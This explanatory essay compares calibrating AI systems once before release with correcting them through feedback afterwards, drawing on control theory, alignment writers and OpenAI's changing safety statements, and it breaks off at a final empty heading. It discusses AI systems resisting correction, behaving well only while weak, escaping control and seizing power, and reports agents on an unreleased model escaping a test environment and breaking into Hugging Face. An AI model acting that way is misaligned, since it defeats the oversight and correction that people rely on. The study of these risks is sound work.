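# Correcting AI systems after release, or calibrating them once before it

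## What is fixed before release and what can be corrected afterwards

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developer trains it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it continues text well. The developer then trains it on examples and ratings of good answers, tests it, and releases it to the public. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models.

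One-time calibration means training, adjusting and testing an AI system before release, with no planned correction afterwards. The alternative is to keep monitoring the system in use and change it when its answers go wrong. Most products get some of both, and the dispute is over how far each can be relied on. Engineers faced the same choice with steam engines, ovens and chemical plants. Control theory, their study of how to keep a system on target, has exact terms for the parts of the problem and a few exact results. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to apply control theory to language models. It treats the weights as the part that determines how the system responds, and the prompt (the text that goes in) as the input that steers it.

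### What the developer settles, and what goes on changing

By release, the developer has settled the weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next unless someone retrains or edits them. The developer has usually also written a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation, and set up filters, which are separate programs that check requests or answers and block some of them. The developer decides whether to release the system based on test results, which describe only the combination of weights, prompt and filters that was tested. If any of the three changes, the developer can only infer from the old results how the changed system will behave.

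Some of this is much easier to change than the rest. A prompt shapes the text while it is present but doesn't change the weights, so Nosrati and colleagues classify its effect as temporary. An edit to the weights is permanent. Researchers judge such an edit by whether it fixes the case in question, whether the fix extends to closely related cases, and whether everything else stays the same. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because one change can disturb several behaviours at once.

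Training often includes a loop of measurement and correction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the language model to score well on them. This loop ends when training does. The word "feedback" describes how the developer made the model. The released weights reflect past ratings, and a new rating from a user won't change them unless someone has arranged for it to. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, accordingly count RLHF and the system prompt among the restraints a developer sets in advance. They add that a customer who reaches the model through a programming interface may be able to replace the prompt or train the restraint away.

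Much still changes after release, even if the developer does nothing. The context, which is the text of the conversation so far, changes with every turn. Each new token depends on all of it, so the same weights can behave differently on the first turn and on the fortieth. Some products also save notes from earlier conversations, called memory, and insert them into later ones. Tools such as web search and databases return different material from one month to the next. New users make requests that nobody tried in testing. The developer may also replace the whole model with a later version.

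Only some of these changes are corrections. Revising a system prompt is a correction if it is meant to bring answers back on target. When a search index fills up with unreliable pages, the answers move off target without anyone intending it.

### Monitoring, correction and learning

People who say that a system "improves with use" often conflate monitoring, correction and learning, each of which can occur without the others. Monitoring is collecting deployment signals, which are any information about a system's behaviour that comes from its real use, such as logs, ratings, complaints and outcomes. Correction is changing something in response. Learning is updating the weights or the memory from what happened in use.

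A company that records complaints but never acts on them is monitoring its system without correcting it. A company that withdraws a faulty version and restores the previous one (a rollback) has corrected the system, but the system has learned nothing, since the restored version is unchanged. A memory feature that stores a mistaken note about a user has learned, in the sense meant here, even though the note will make its later answers worse.

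In engineering, too, most monitoring leads to no action. The Open University gives the example of a drying oven that must stay within 8 °C of a set temperature. A device measures the temperature and sends a signal to alter an input only if the temperature is outside those limits. Someone has to choose the limits, which is harder for a language model than for an oven because "too many wrong answers" has no natural unit.

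Methods for monitoring AI systems after release are still immature. The US standards institute NIST (2026) drew on three workshops and a literature review to list the gaps, barriers and open questions in this monitoring, and recorded repeated calls for guidance on methods as basic as field studies and incident monitoring. NIST considers monitoring crucial because AI systems vary in ways that are hard to predict. Less predictable systems therefore depend more on methods that practitioners say they do not yet have.

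### Three time scales

Correction can take place within a session, between versions, or through rules and institutions.

Correction within a session takes seconds or minutes. For example, a user objects to an answer and the model produces another, or a filter stops a reply halfway. Some research methods are faster, such as LiSeCo, which Nosrati and colleagues describe. A small detector reads the model's internal state at each layer as the model produces text. If the state lies outside a region that the researchers have marked as safe, the method shifts it back by the smallest sufficient amount. The weights don't change, and the effect ends with the answer. The method has a mathematical guarantee, but only for the attribute that the researchers chose to detect, and they must first train the detectors on representative data.

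Correction between versions takes days to months. The developer gathers signals from many conversations, decides what went wrong, and rewrites the system prompt, adjusts a filter, retrains the model or rolls it back. The fix reaches all users, including those who never noticed the fault.

The slowest corrections come through regulators, courts, insurers and standards bodies. Manheim and Homewood list liability for harm, appeals against automated decisions, and reports of accidents and near misses. Some of these can repair an individual case. Others don't repair the original failure, but they can keep it from recurring, warn other firms, and give managers a reason to be more careful.

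Manheim and Homewood also point out that a feedback mechanism in a deployed system is either something its builders installed before deployment or a later modification prompted by a review or policy decision. This slightly weakens the contrast between the two camps, because faster corrections depend more on work done before release. A detector that acts within a second, for example, has to be trained and connected by the day of release.

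### The vocabulary of control

Seven terms describe nearly all of what is fixed before release and what can be corrected afterwards. The table's everyday example is a heated house, and its AI example is an assistant that answers customers' questions about a shop's refund rules.

| Term | Meaning | In the house | In the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set point | The target value or behaviour to maintain | 20 °C | Answers that match the refund rules |
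| Sensor | Whatever measures the behaviour to be corrected | Thermometer | A grader that checks a sample of answers against the rules |
| Actuator | Whatever changes the behaviour | Boiler | A revised system prompt |
| Disturbance | An outside influence that moves the system off target | An open window | A wave of questions about a product the tests left out |
| Delay | The time from a deviation to the moment its correction takes effect | The half hour the radiators need to warm the room | The three days between the first wrong answers and the new prompt |
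| Feedforward | Acting on a prediction of what will happen, without measuring the result | Turning up the heating because the forecast promises frost | Adding the terms of next week's sale to the prompt |
| Feedback | Measuring the result and acting on its distance from the target | The thermostat starts the boiler when the room is too cold | The grader finds errors, the developer rewrites the prompt, and the grader checks again |

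*A Model-Based Fuzzy Control Approach to Achieving Adaptation with Contextual Uncertainties* (2017) is about software that adjusts itself while running. It calls feedforward proactive and feedback retroactive, and combines the two.

Feedforward comes in two forms. In one-time calibration, a designer works out in advance which setting should hit the target and leaves it there. In the other form, the system measures a disturbance as it arrives and counters it before it reaches the output, as a filter does when it reads a request and blocks it before the model answers. Feedforward is therefore broader than one-time calibration, since such a filter keeps working long after release, even though nobody measures the result.

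### A system with one input

Suppose that a system has a single setting, u, and that its output is

output = 2u + 3.

A system's output is 2u + 3, where u is a setting the designer chooses. The target output is 10, so the right setting is 3.5, but the designer does not know the formula. From tests before release, the designer believes the output is 1.8u + 2 and so sets u to about 4.44. The real system then outputs about 11.89, which is 1.89 too high. If nobody measures the output in use, the error stays at 1.89 for as long as the system runs.

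Now let someone measure the output after each round and lower u by 0.4 times the miss.

| Round | Setting u | Output | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.44 | 11.89 | 1.89 |
| 1 | 3.69 | 10.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 3.54 | 10.08 | 0.08 |

Lowering u by 0.4 times the miss lowers the output by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 times the miss, so a fifth of it remains after every round. Engineers call the 0.8 the loop gain: how strongly a measured error is acted on, multiplied by how strongly the system responds. At no point did anyone have to find out that the true constant was 3 and not 2. The designer's estimate of 1.8 for the slope was wrong as well, and it was good enough, because it gave the right direction and roughly the right size of step. (There is a ceiling: had u changed by the whole miss each time, the output would have jumped between 11.89 and 8.11 for ever.)

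The difference grows when the world changes after release. If the constant rises from 3 to 5, the fixed setting of 4.44 gives 13.89, and its miss doubles. The corrected system also moves off, to 12.08, but two more rounds of correction bring it to 10.42 and then 10.08. These rounds use the same rule as before, and no one has to identify the cause of the change.

### The 100 per cent rule

Prediction would have done even better if someone had foreseen the change. A rise of 2 in the constant raises the output by 2. If the designer forecasts a rise of 1.8 and cancels it in advance, users only ever see an error of 0.2. A forecast of 3 leaves the output 1 too low, which halves the original error. A forecast of 4 leaves it 2 too low, so the error is as large as with no correction, and a forecast above 4 or with the wrong sign makes it larger.

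If the true disturbance is d and the forecast is p, cancelling the forecast leaves a share |d − p| / |d| of the disturbance. This reduces the error only if the share is below one, meaning that the forecast is off by less than 100 per cent of the true effect. *Feedforward Control under the Presence of Uncertainty* (Faanes and Skogestad, 2003) derives the rule for linear systems, in which effects add up and scale in proportion. It shows that when a controller is built by inverting the designer's model, the ratio of the error with feedforward (cancelling the predicted disturbance) to the error without it equals the model's relative error.

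Two modest errors can together reach the 100 per cent limit. In an example from Faanes and Skogestad, the actuator is 33 per cent stronger than the model assumes and the disturbance is 33 per cent weaker. The correction is then about twice as large as it should be, so the output misses the target by about as much as it would with no correction, but on the other side. Timing matters too, because if the disturbance comes and goes in waves, a correction that is half a wave late adds to it and at worst doubles the error.

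The same arithmetic applies to a language model when its behaviour can be measured on a single scale. Suppose a developer expects answers to a new group of users to be 100 words longer than intended, and adds an instruction that shortens them by 100 words. If the answers would have been only 40 words too long, they are now 60 words too short, and the developer would have had a smaller error by waiting. For behaviour with no single scale, such as whether advice is sound, the rule is only an analogy.

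The rule also covers only whether a forecast helps at all, and a forecast can help without being good enough. Faanes and Skogestad show that to hold the output within a given tolerance by prediction alone, the relative error must be smaller than the tolerance divided by the size of the disturbance's effect. If a disturbance would push the output to a hundred times the tolerance, the model must be accurate to within one per cent. That is presumably why NPTEL's *Other control strategies*, teaching material from an Indian programme of online engineering courses, lists a "near perfect" model among the requirements of feedforward, along with a measurement of every disturbance that affects the system.

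### What feedback requires in return

Feedback needs neither of those things. It responds to the error itself, whatever the cause, so it can handle causes that nobody listed. But it does need a measurement, a working actuator, and time.

Correction depends on the measurement as prediction depended on the model, so errors in the measurement carry over into the result. If the sensor in the example reads half a unit too low, the loop will settle at 10.5 and show no error. Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the one thing every form of oversight needs, and note that having a human reviewer does not guarantee it. A person watching live as a language model changes the code of a complex program may be unable to tell what the change will do, since often the program's own developers cannot.

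A developer who publishes a model's weights for anyone to download may have no way to correct the copies afterwards. Other people run them, generally without the developer's oversight. Users can fine-tune the safeguards away, and releasing a better version does not replace the copies already in circulation. Publishing the weights is therefore close to one-time calibration, even if the developer intended to make corrections later.

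Feedback can respond only after the first error has happened. This may be acceptable when the harm can be undone. Manheim and Homewood give the example of banks, which catch some fraud only after the payment and then reverse it. When the harm cannot be undone, the correction protects only people affected later. According to Faanes and Skogestad, feedback is insensitive to errors in the designer's model only for changes slow enough for the feedback loop to follow. A developer who reviews complaints every Monday can correct a drift that builds up over a season, but not a fault that appears on Tuesday morning and is gone by the evening.

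## The case for continuing feedback

People who favour feedback despite its limits argue that calibrating a system once, before release, requires a forecast nobody can make. Most of them write about alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want. They are concerned with systems that act for months or years with little supervision, which gives small mistakes time to grow.

### A car without sensors

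Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, argues for continuing feedback using the example of a self-driving car with no sensors that must drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Its programmers have to work out every turn of the wheel and press of the pedals before it sets off. In principle they could, if they knew exactly how the weather would develop, how much grip each stretch of road had and where every other car would be. Shah doubts that anyone will ever manage it, even with powerful AI, because some of the forecasts will be slightly wrong and the errors will build up along the way.

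A car that points one degree off course drifts about 17 metres sideways for every kilometre it travels, so after 600 kilometres it is about 10 kilometres off course. If a camera lets it return to its line every 100 metres, it stays within 2 metres of that line. A real drive without these corrections would go worse, because each error also makes later instructions wrong. For example, a car running behind schedule would make a timed turn before it reached the junction.

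Control theory has theorems to the same effect. For motion tasks, engineers can build feedback controllers that provably reach the goal safely even if an opponent pushes the vehicle, provided the pushes are limited in size. Without sensors, such a guarantee is usually impossible, because almost any plan fixed in advance will fail under some pattern of pushes.

Shah criticizes the ambition in alignment to learn from human data a complete account of what people value, precise enough to tell a system how to act in any future. He compares a system built this way to the car without sensors. People's values change as they meet new technologies and circumstances, and the system can't respond to those changes, just as the car can't respond to wind and traffic. A system that acts for a long time therefore needs fresh information about what people want. Shah requires only that the design have some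 way to take in this information, not that the system consult its users every few minutes. The updates would be unnecessary if a builder really had loaded the complete account.

He also sees a danger in the most obvious design, in which a system keeps a running estimate of what people want and always does whatever scores best on the current estimate. Disabling the updates may score very well, because an update would turn the system towards other aims.

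### A target that nobody can state

Shah acknowledges that the comparison with driving fails at one point. The programmers know where Los Angeles is, but in alignment nobody knows the destination, including the people who give the feedback. Someone who finds 20 °C comfortable can set a thermostat to it, but no one can specify as precisely how a capable system should act in circumstances nobody has met. People's answers will sometimes be poor guides, so Shah concludes that developers must also look after the process by which people find out what they want, and guard it against manipulation.

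He worries less that the questions will become too hard for people. He reasons that if only very hard questions remain, people have probably already settled the simpler ones, including those that matter for survival, and AI tools can help with the rest. This is more optimism than argument, since it assumes that the easy questions come first.

Later work on language models treats the moving target as a practical problem. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of how such models can go on learning, points out that when a regulation changes or users discover a new kind of failure, the developer has to run the whole RLHF procedure again. The survey proposes a different quantity for training to make as small as possible:

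loss = P + λR − γM.

Here P measures how badly the model meets current preferences, and R measures how far it has moved from earlier versions that behaved well. M is an optional credit for keeping or consulting a record of past preferences, and λ and γ set the weight of the last two terms. If λ is zero, each update can overwrite what earlier updates achieved, and if λ is very large, the model hardly changes and the new regulation has no effect. The formula shows how to adapt a model to changing preferences without losing what earlier updates achieved. It doesn't specify whose preferences go into P, although the survey notes that people sometimes disagree about what the model should do.

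The target for calibration also moves because people adapt to the system. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) draws on a review by Shen and colleagues of more than 400 papers, which describes alignment as a two-way process in which developers fit the system to people and people revise their expectations as they use it. On this view, people and the system maintain alignment together, and much of it lies in who notices and repairs misunderstandings, which tests of the model alone cannot measure.

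A mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) predicts that alignment will decay once correction stops. It describes a population of AI systems of several types that copy themselves at different rates. At first people penalise badly behaved types by restricting their deployment, and the aligned type spreads. Once the penalties end, whichever type multiplies fastest takes over. In the paper's example, the aligned type loses 5 per cent of its relative abundance in each of 50 rounds of copying within one human generation, which leaves about 8 per cent (0.95⁵⁰) of its former share.

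The result depends heavily on the assumed disadvantage. At 1 per cent per round instead of 5, about 60 per cent would remain, and with no disadvantage there would be no decay. Nobody has measured this disadvantage for real systems. More usefully, the paper finds that temporary control changes how many systems of each type exist but not which type does best afterwards. Its remedy is also ongoing, since people have to keep offering benefits that favour aligned systems.

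### The rocket aimed once

In *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem* (February 2025), AI researcher Beren Millidge applied the argument to systems that change themselves. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Millidge regards models that stop learning after training as the easy case, for which developers already have moderately reliable methods. Systems that keep learning are harder because a system that starts out well may not stay that way.

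He asks the reader to imagine a world that builds rockets but has never thought of feedback. Its engineers plan to reach Mars by launching at exactly the right angle and letting the rocket coast. Turbulence and small variations in thrust change the angle slightly, and the rocket misses by millions of kilometres. On a straight path of 200 million kilometres, the launch would have to be accurate to about a thousandth of a degree, since Mars is less than 7,000 kilometres across. The world's scientists conclude that nobody can ever reach another planet. Their reasoning is correct for a rocket that no one can steer. Real spacecraft arrive because they measure their course and fire thrusters to correct it.

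Millidge thinks much writing on alignment repeats the mistake by assuming that developers must load exactly the right values before self-improvement begins and then hope the values survive. He agrees that this approach would almost certainly fail, but he attributes the difficulty to the lack of correction along the way.

He claims three advantages for feedback. First, the starting point matters less. A rocket can leave the atmosphere at a slightly wrong angle and recover, but not if it starts out pointing at the ground. Similarly, a developer needs a model whose values are good enough for feedback to correct. He believes some existing models, such as Claude, may qualify, but this is a guess because nobody has established how good the values must be.

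Feedback also tolerates errors in the designer's model, as the example with one input showed. Millidge adds that even a complicated system responds roughly linearly to small changes near its target, so a crude approximation is good enough to correct it, and the correction keeps the system in the region where the approximation holds. This reasoning is sound unless something knocks the system out of that region, in which case the approximation fails when correction is most needed.

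Finally, a simple controller can govern a complicated system. A thermostat has no model of how heat moves through a house, and hunger and thirst steer the behaviour of animals far more complex than those signals. Millidge infers that weaker AI systems might be able to control much more capable ones. This is the boldest of his three claims and has the least support. The examples show that a controller can be much simpler than the system it controls when that system isn't working against it, but a capable AI system could learn how its controller works and resist it.

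### What the loop would need

Millidge lists what such a feedback loop would need, without claiming that one exists. The first requirement is sensors, meaning tests that run often and quickly and cover most of the ways a model's values could go wrong. Developers have an advantage here over engineers in the physical world because they can read every weight and every intermediate result of the computation. But they can't yet interpret most of what they read, and Millidge concedes that full visibility probably requires large advances.

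The actuators he suggests are retraining, editing the weights, and steering the model's internal state while it runs. They must cover the different directions in which a model can drift, and each must push in the correct direction. In his example, a controller can still work if a dial marked "go left" turns the vehicle left by an unpredictable amount, but no controller will help if the dial turns it right.

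The loop also needs a set point and a way to compute the system's distance from it. Finally, corrections must arrive quickly, because a long enough delay can make a controllable system uncontrollable. Millidge thinks that AI has an advantage over physical systems here, because a developer can pause a self-improving system after each round and test it before letting it continue, while an engineer cannot pause a rocket in flight. If improvement means retraining large models, each round would take weeks or months, which is slow enough for people to take part in the loop themselves.

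### The commenters' objections

Readers who commented on the essay at LessWrong, a discussion forum, mostly accepted that feedback would matter but doubted that the requirements could be met. One called the set point very vague. Millidge had anticipated this objection and listed a mathematical definition of the target among the things to be supplied. He also makes the task somewhat easier by aiming for an aligned region instead of a single point. But a region still needs a boundary, and he doesn't say who would draw it or how, so the objection remains unanswered.

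The same reader argued that nobody can reliably measure how far a model is from the target, and that control theory would add nothing if someone could. Engineers developed its tools for systems over which they have only limited influence, such as a heavy rocket steered by a thruster. A developer can change any of a model's weights directly, so with a trustworthy measure of alignment, the developer could adjust the weights until the measure reached its best value.

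This objection is half right. Adjusting weights step by step against a measurement is already a feedback loop, and *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes RLHF this way. A system that keeps changing would also need repeated adjustment. The objection therefore weakens Millidge's hope that control theory holds ready-made insights much more than his claim that correction has to continue. The reader's further point, about Goodhart's law, is harder to answer. A measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it, and a feedback loop optimises whatever its sensor measures. Millidge asks for many different kinds of sensor, which may slow the problem down but gives no reason to think it goes away.

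Another commenter complained that nobody knows the "physics" of self-improvement. Rocket engineers can plot a course to Mars and check the rocket's position against it, but nobody can plot how a system's values will change through many rounds of redesign. Millidge had said that researchers need at least a rough grasp of these dynamics and that a rough grasp is enough, but he can't rely on the second claim until someone has that grasp.

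Another worry is that AI systems may change in jumps. The commenter wrote that control theory often deals with quantities that vary smoothly, while self-improvement proceeds in finite steps, and a small step may have a large effect when a system crosses some threshold of capability. Engineers routinely correct systems in rounds, so steps are not an obstacle in themselves. Pausing after each round gives people time to measure the system, but if one round carries it far outside the correctable region, they will measure it too late. Millidge's text does not answer this objection.

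*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah and his colleagues at Google DeepMind, provides part of the case for continuing feedback. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people at most intellectual work.) The paper explicitly assumes that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. This lets the researchers test their methods on present systems and repair them as they go. They can accept some surprises, provided that a model doesn't go from useless to reliable at a task in one step, that surprises are rare enough to handle with reasonable resources, and that each is confined to a narrow skill. The less predictable the improvements, the wider the safety margins must be, until adequate protection becomes impractical.

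Supporters of continuing feedback cite a historical search by Grace and colleagues, which found that a few technologies made more than a century's progress at once by at least one measure, but that such cases were rare. They add that language models have almost never gone from chance level to above 90 per cent on a task in a single step of scaling. Both findings concern capabilities, and neither shows that a model's tendency to follow instructions changes as smoothly as its ability to do so.

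The commenter's remaining objection is that Millidge misread the pessimists he was answering. On the commenter's reading, they expect the first capable system to have the wrong goals already, and to accept correction only because it is too weak to gain anything by refusing. As its successors became more capable, they would recognise that they could achieve their goals better without human interference. Millidge instead answered the claim that a slightly wrong starting point leads to ever larger deviations. The commenter does not share the pessimists' fear, but thinks it is the one that needs an answer.

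Millidge doesn't fully answer the objection that a system might resist correction. He recommends starting with a model that is well aligned and corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction, and he expects a mostly aligned system to cooperate with being paused. The pessimists deny that the model will start out this way. Shah's theorems don't answer the objection either, because they cover only pushes of limited size, and a system that grows more capable has no fixed limit on how hard it can push back. Feedback can deal with drift, but whether it can deal with resistance depends on what the developer achieved before the feedback loop began.

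Several commenters also questioned how new these ideas were. One estimated that more than 80 per cent of feedback control would in practice consist of human oversight and using AI systems to help align their successors. Another noted that people on the forum had been calling for the same things for over 15 years, while AI companies were forecasting self-improvement within one to three years.

### Learning from one release to the next

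AI companies have adopted a more modest form of the argument, in which developers use what they learn from one released model to improve the next. The most prominent statement is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive as a single sudden event. If that were so, developers could only rehearse for the event, and they would treat present systems with more caution than their abilities seem to justify. The company now expected a series of steadily more useful systems. It argued that developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". Under this practice, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, a developer releases a system, learns from how people use it, and improves the safeguards.

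OpenAI qualified its case for continuing feedback, saying that lessons from earlier models are useful but not conclusive for later ones, and that developers should begin to counter a risk before it fully appears. If a model's risks ever outweighed its benefits, the company might restrict it to trusted users, or release only tools that the model had developed.

The caveat about earlier models matters more than its place in the text suggests. A thermostat measures and heats the same room, but a developer who applies a lesson from one model to its successor is making a forecast about a system that nobody has used yet. Iterative deployment is therefore feedback on the current model and feedforward for the next, and the feedforward works only to the extent that the two models are similar. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports a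 similar point that Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made to the magazine *Fortune*. He thought that the approach works best when releases are very frequent and the changes between them are minor, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems differed so little.

### The dispute over GPT-2

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI cited its handling of GPT-2 as an example of excessive caution. It announced the language model, which could write a few coherent paragraphs, in February 2019 but at first withheld the full version for fear of misuse. OpenAI attributed this decision to the old belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

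Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI at the time and later headed its policy research, rejected the account. Nolan reports that he praised most of the statement but said the GPT-2 release was fully consistent with iterative deployment. The company had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. Brundage said none of this rested on a belief that AGI would come suddenly.

OpenAI's posts from 2019 support him on the procedure. They describe a company that released a little, looked at the results and then released more, though they don't show what individual employees believed about AGI. Six months into the process, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and that research partners at Cornell had found that machine-written text could convince people. Other organisations had already published bigger models by the time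 OpenAI released its largest version later that year, but OpenAI kept to its original schedule to give other developers a test case of a complete staged release.

Brundage cared about the history because of the lesson OpenAI drew from it. If the caution of 2019 was a mistake, concern about the next model looks alarmist until someone produces overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced systems. He was, in effect, objecting that OpenAI set the threshold for action too high. His own position favours feedback as much as the company's does.

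Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made a similar argument in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He agreed that releasing current models does more good than harm, given proper precautions. He recalled that in 2019 critics wanted OpenAI to publish the full model at once, for anyone to copy. The fears about it proved unfounded, but releasing it in steps let OpenAI find that out while it could still withdraw the model. In his view, iterative deployment is a good policy only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. He added that a company can responsibly release models far more aggressively if it keeps the weights private.

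Mowshowitz rejected the assumption of smooth progress. He counted several OpenAI releases, including GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1, as plausible breaks with what came before. He most fears a break at which safety methods stop working just as failures become more dangerous, because a rise in capability could cause both. Experience with earlier models would then be falsely reassuring.

Learning from released products also suits a company that sells them, as The Decoder, a news site on AI, observed. Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI's reasons are mainly commercial and that the safety argument happens, for now, to support the same approach. That argument can be correct even if it is convenient, but OpenAI would have had a commercial motive to release its models without it.

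### Smooth does not mean slow

A single author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, objected to the word "continuous". MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* says that in AI forecasting the word means that progress follows the trend one would have extrapolated from the past, not that progress is gradual. Being able to predict a change doesn't make it manageable, and OpenAI itself expected AI to start transforming the world within a few years and eventually to make it more different from today's world than today's is from that of the 1500s.

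In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah and his colleagues assume that capability improves smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, but they explicitly do not assume that it improves smoothly over calendar time. If AI systems take over much of AI research, the research effort per month could rise steeply, and capabilities would rise with it without departing from the trend. The paper concludes that people might have very little time to react, so safety work would also have to speed up with the help of AI. The case for continuing feedback then depends on whether corrections can speed up as much as AI progress does.

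The MIRI author also objected to OpenAI treating "embracing uncertainty", one of its listed principles, as a reason to learn by deploying. The author argued that scientific method does not oblige anyone to run an experiment that might kill everyone, and that a company building systems with that risk must show that they are safe. This argument is strong for a system whose first serious failure might leave no chance to correct it, but has no force for a customer-service assistant that gets a refund rule wrong.

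### How the position changed in 2026

OpenAI restated its view in July 2026, after pausing and then restoring limited internal access to a model that works for long periods on its own. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers also need close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. This is Shah's argument applied to testing. However, the feedback loop now begins earlier, since OpenAI learned from employees using the model under observation before any wider release.

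The same month, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the episode the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. He added that alignment cannot be solved once and set aside. According to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*, he had said in September that earlier safety frameworks focused on deploying finished models and that developers must now also examine models still in training. OpenAI had begun to write safety cases before certain training runs. A safety case is a structured argument that a step is safe enough to take.

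By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) also reports that the company trains its most advanced models without live internet access and that it held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which needed more time to meet its standards. The company still learns from use, but it has moved much of the measuring to stages where an error can do less damage.

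The burden of proof has also shifted towards developers, at least on paper. In an essay of 30 November 2026, summarised in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. This is much closer to what Brundage and the MIRI author had asked for than to the 2025 statement. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models, which would make effective monitoring a condition for going further.

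## The case for getting it right before release

A developer who has to demonstrate safeguards before passing a threshold can't wait to see what goes wrong in use. Some writers on AI think all the most important work has to be done before release. They give four reasons, which rest on different premises: some failures would leave nobody to learn from them, nobody can recall published copies of a model, a good enough design might need no correction, and developers might be able to prove mathematically how a system will behave before they release it.

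### Failures that allow no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, gave the best-known version of the first argument in his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), which MIRI publishes in a later edited form. He writes that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time anyone runs an AI so capable that it would kill everyone if its aims were wrong. Researchers usually learn which ideas work by watching the others fail, but nobody would survive this failure to learn from it.

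Developers can't teach a system to behave well in dangerous conditions by letting it do lethal things and marking them as errors. They have to train it while it is too weak to do much harm, and rely on the good behaviour carrying over to conditions in which it could do serious harm. Yudkowsky expects this to go wrong because greater intelligence opens up options that the weaker system never had. For example, a system can overpower its makers only once it is capable enough, so earlier tests can't show directly what it would do then. A system that understands its situation might also choose to behave well only while it is weak. If capabilities rise quickly, he expects many such problems to appear at about the same time.

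Yudkowsky thinks researchers would work out which alignment ideas work if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, so he does not claim that alignment is impossible. He says he would accept a powerful and useful system with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, but he believes present methods do not meet even that standard.

### What the phrase does and does not imply

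Joe Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) that critical tries are common. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water would die if it were poisoned, with no chance to learn from the mistake. People do not worry about this because poison is very unlikely. The lack of a second chance is therefore alarming only if there is also some reason to expect failure.

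The phrase doesn't imply that people learn nothing beforehand, either. They might catch a weaker AI trying to take over, and could then study how the attempt happened. Carlsmith also notes that people sometimes get complex things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, after enough practice on similar problems where mistakes do less harm. He thinks much of the worry comes from a separate claim, that low-stakes work with AI teaches too little about the high-stakes case. This would be true if, for example, AI systems worked against attempts to discover their motives.

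Carlsmith places the critical try at the first moment when AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. From then on, safety depends on their choices rather than limits on their abilities. He distinguishes four ways this could happen.

| Who could disempower humanity | What might keep the situation from arising |
|---|---|
| One AI agent acting alone | Keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single agent |
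| Several agents working together | Relying less on AI agents to restrain one another, and making it hard for them to coordinate |
| Several agents seeking power separately within a short period | Hardest of the four to prevent, since blocking coordination is not enough |
| Several agents seeking power separately over a long period | Noticing and correcting each case before the next one |

Feedback matters most when AI agents escape human control. Suppose one agent escapes and begins to gather power, and another does the same six months later. People might regain full control between the two escapes, but they would be much less likely to if the escapes came a few days apart. Whether people get a second attempt after such a failure depends partly on how long they take to correct it, and they can shorten that time.

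Some alignment researchers doubt that a critical try is coming. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he thinks current strategies will be enough. He argues that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, because models cost too much, improve too slowly during training, and have so far progressed very smoothly, so developers can fail many times and learn from it. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also expects to improve safeguards step by step along with the models. But he says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because the models are not yet really superhuman.

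A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a discussion of a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that even with smooth progress, people can learn from some failures but will be killed by others. However small the steps, people must still apply what they learned from the survivable failures to preventing the fatal ones. This is correct, but lessons carry over better when the step is small.

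*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's near-certainty. It argues that people need to align only a system that is not much smarter than they are, doing work they can still evaluate. That system then aligns a slightly more capable successor, and so on. Small failure rates would compound under this plan. If each handover has an independent 97 per cent chance of preserving alignment, a chain of 20 has only a 54 per cent chance of success.

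Yudkowsky is right that nobody can correct a failure that removes the people who would correct it. For such failures, everything learned from weaker systems is only a prediction about the stronger one. The outcome therefore depends on preparation, though that doesn't show that anyone can prepare well enough. The preparation may also have to be finished before release, because a more dangerous model could cause such a failure during training or testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

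### Releases that nobody can recall

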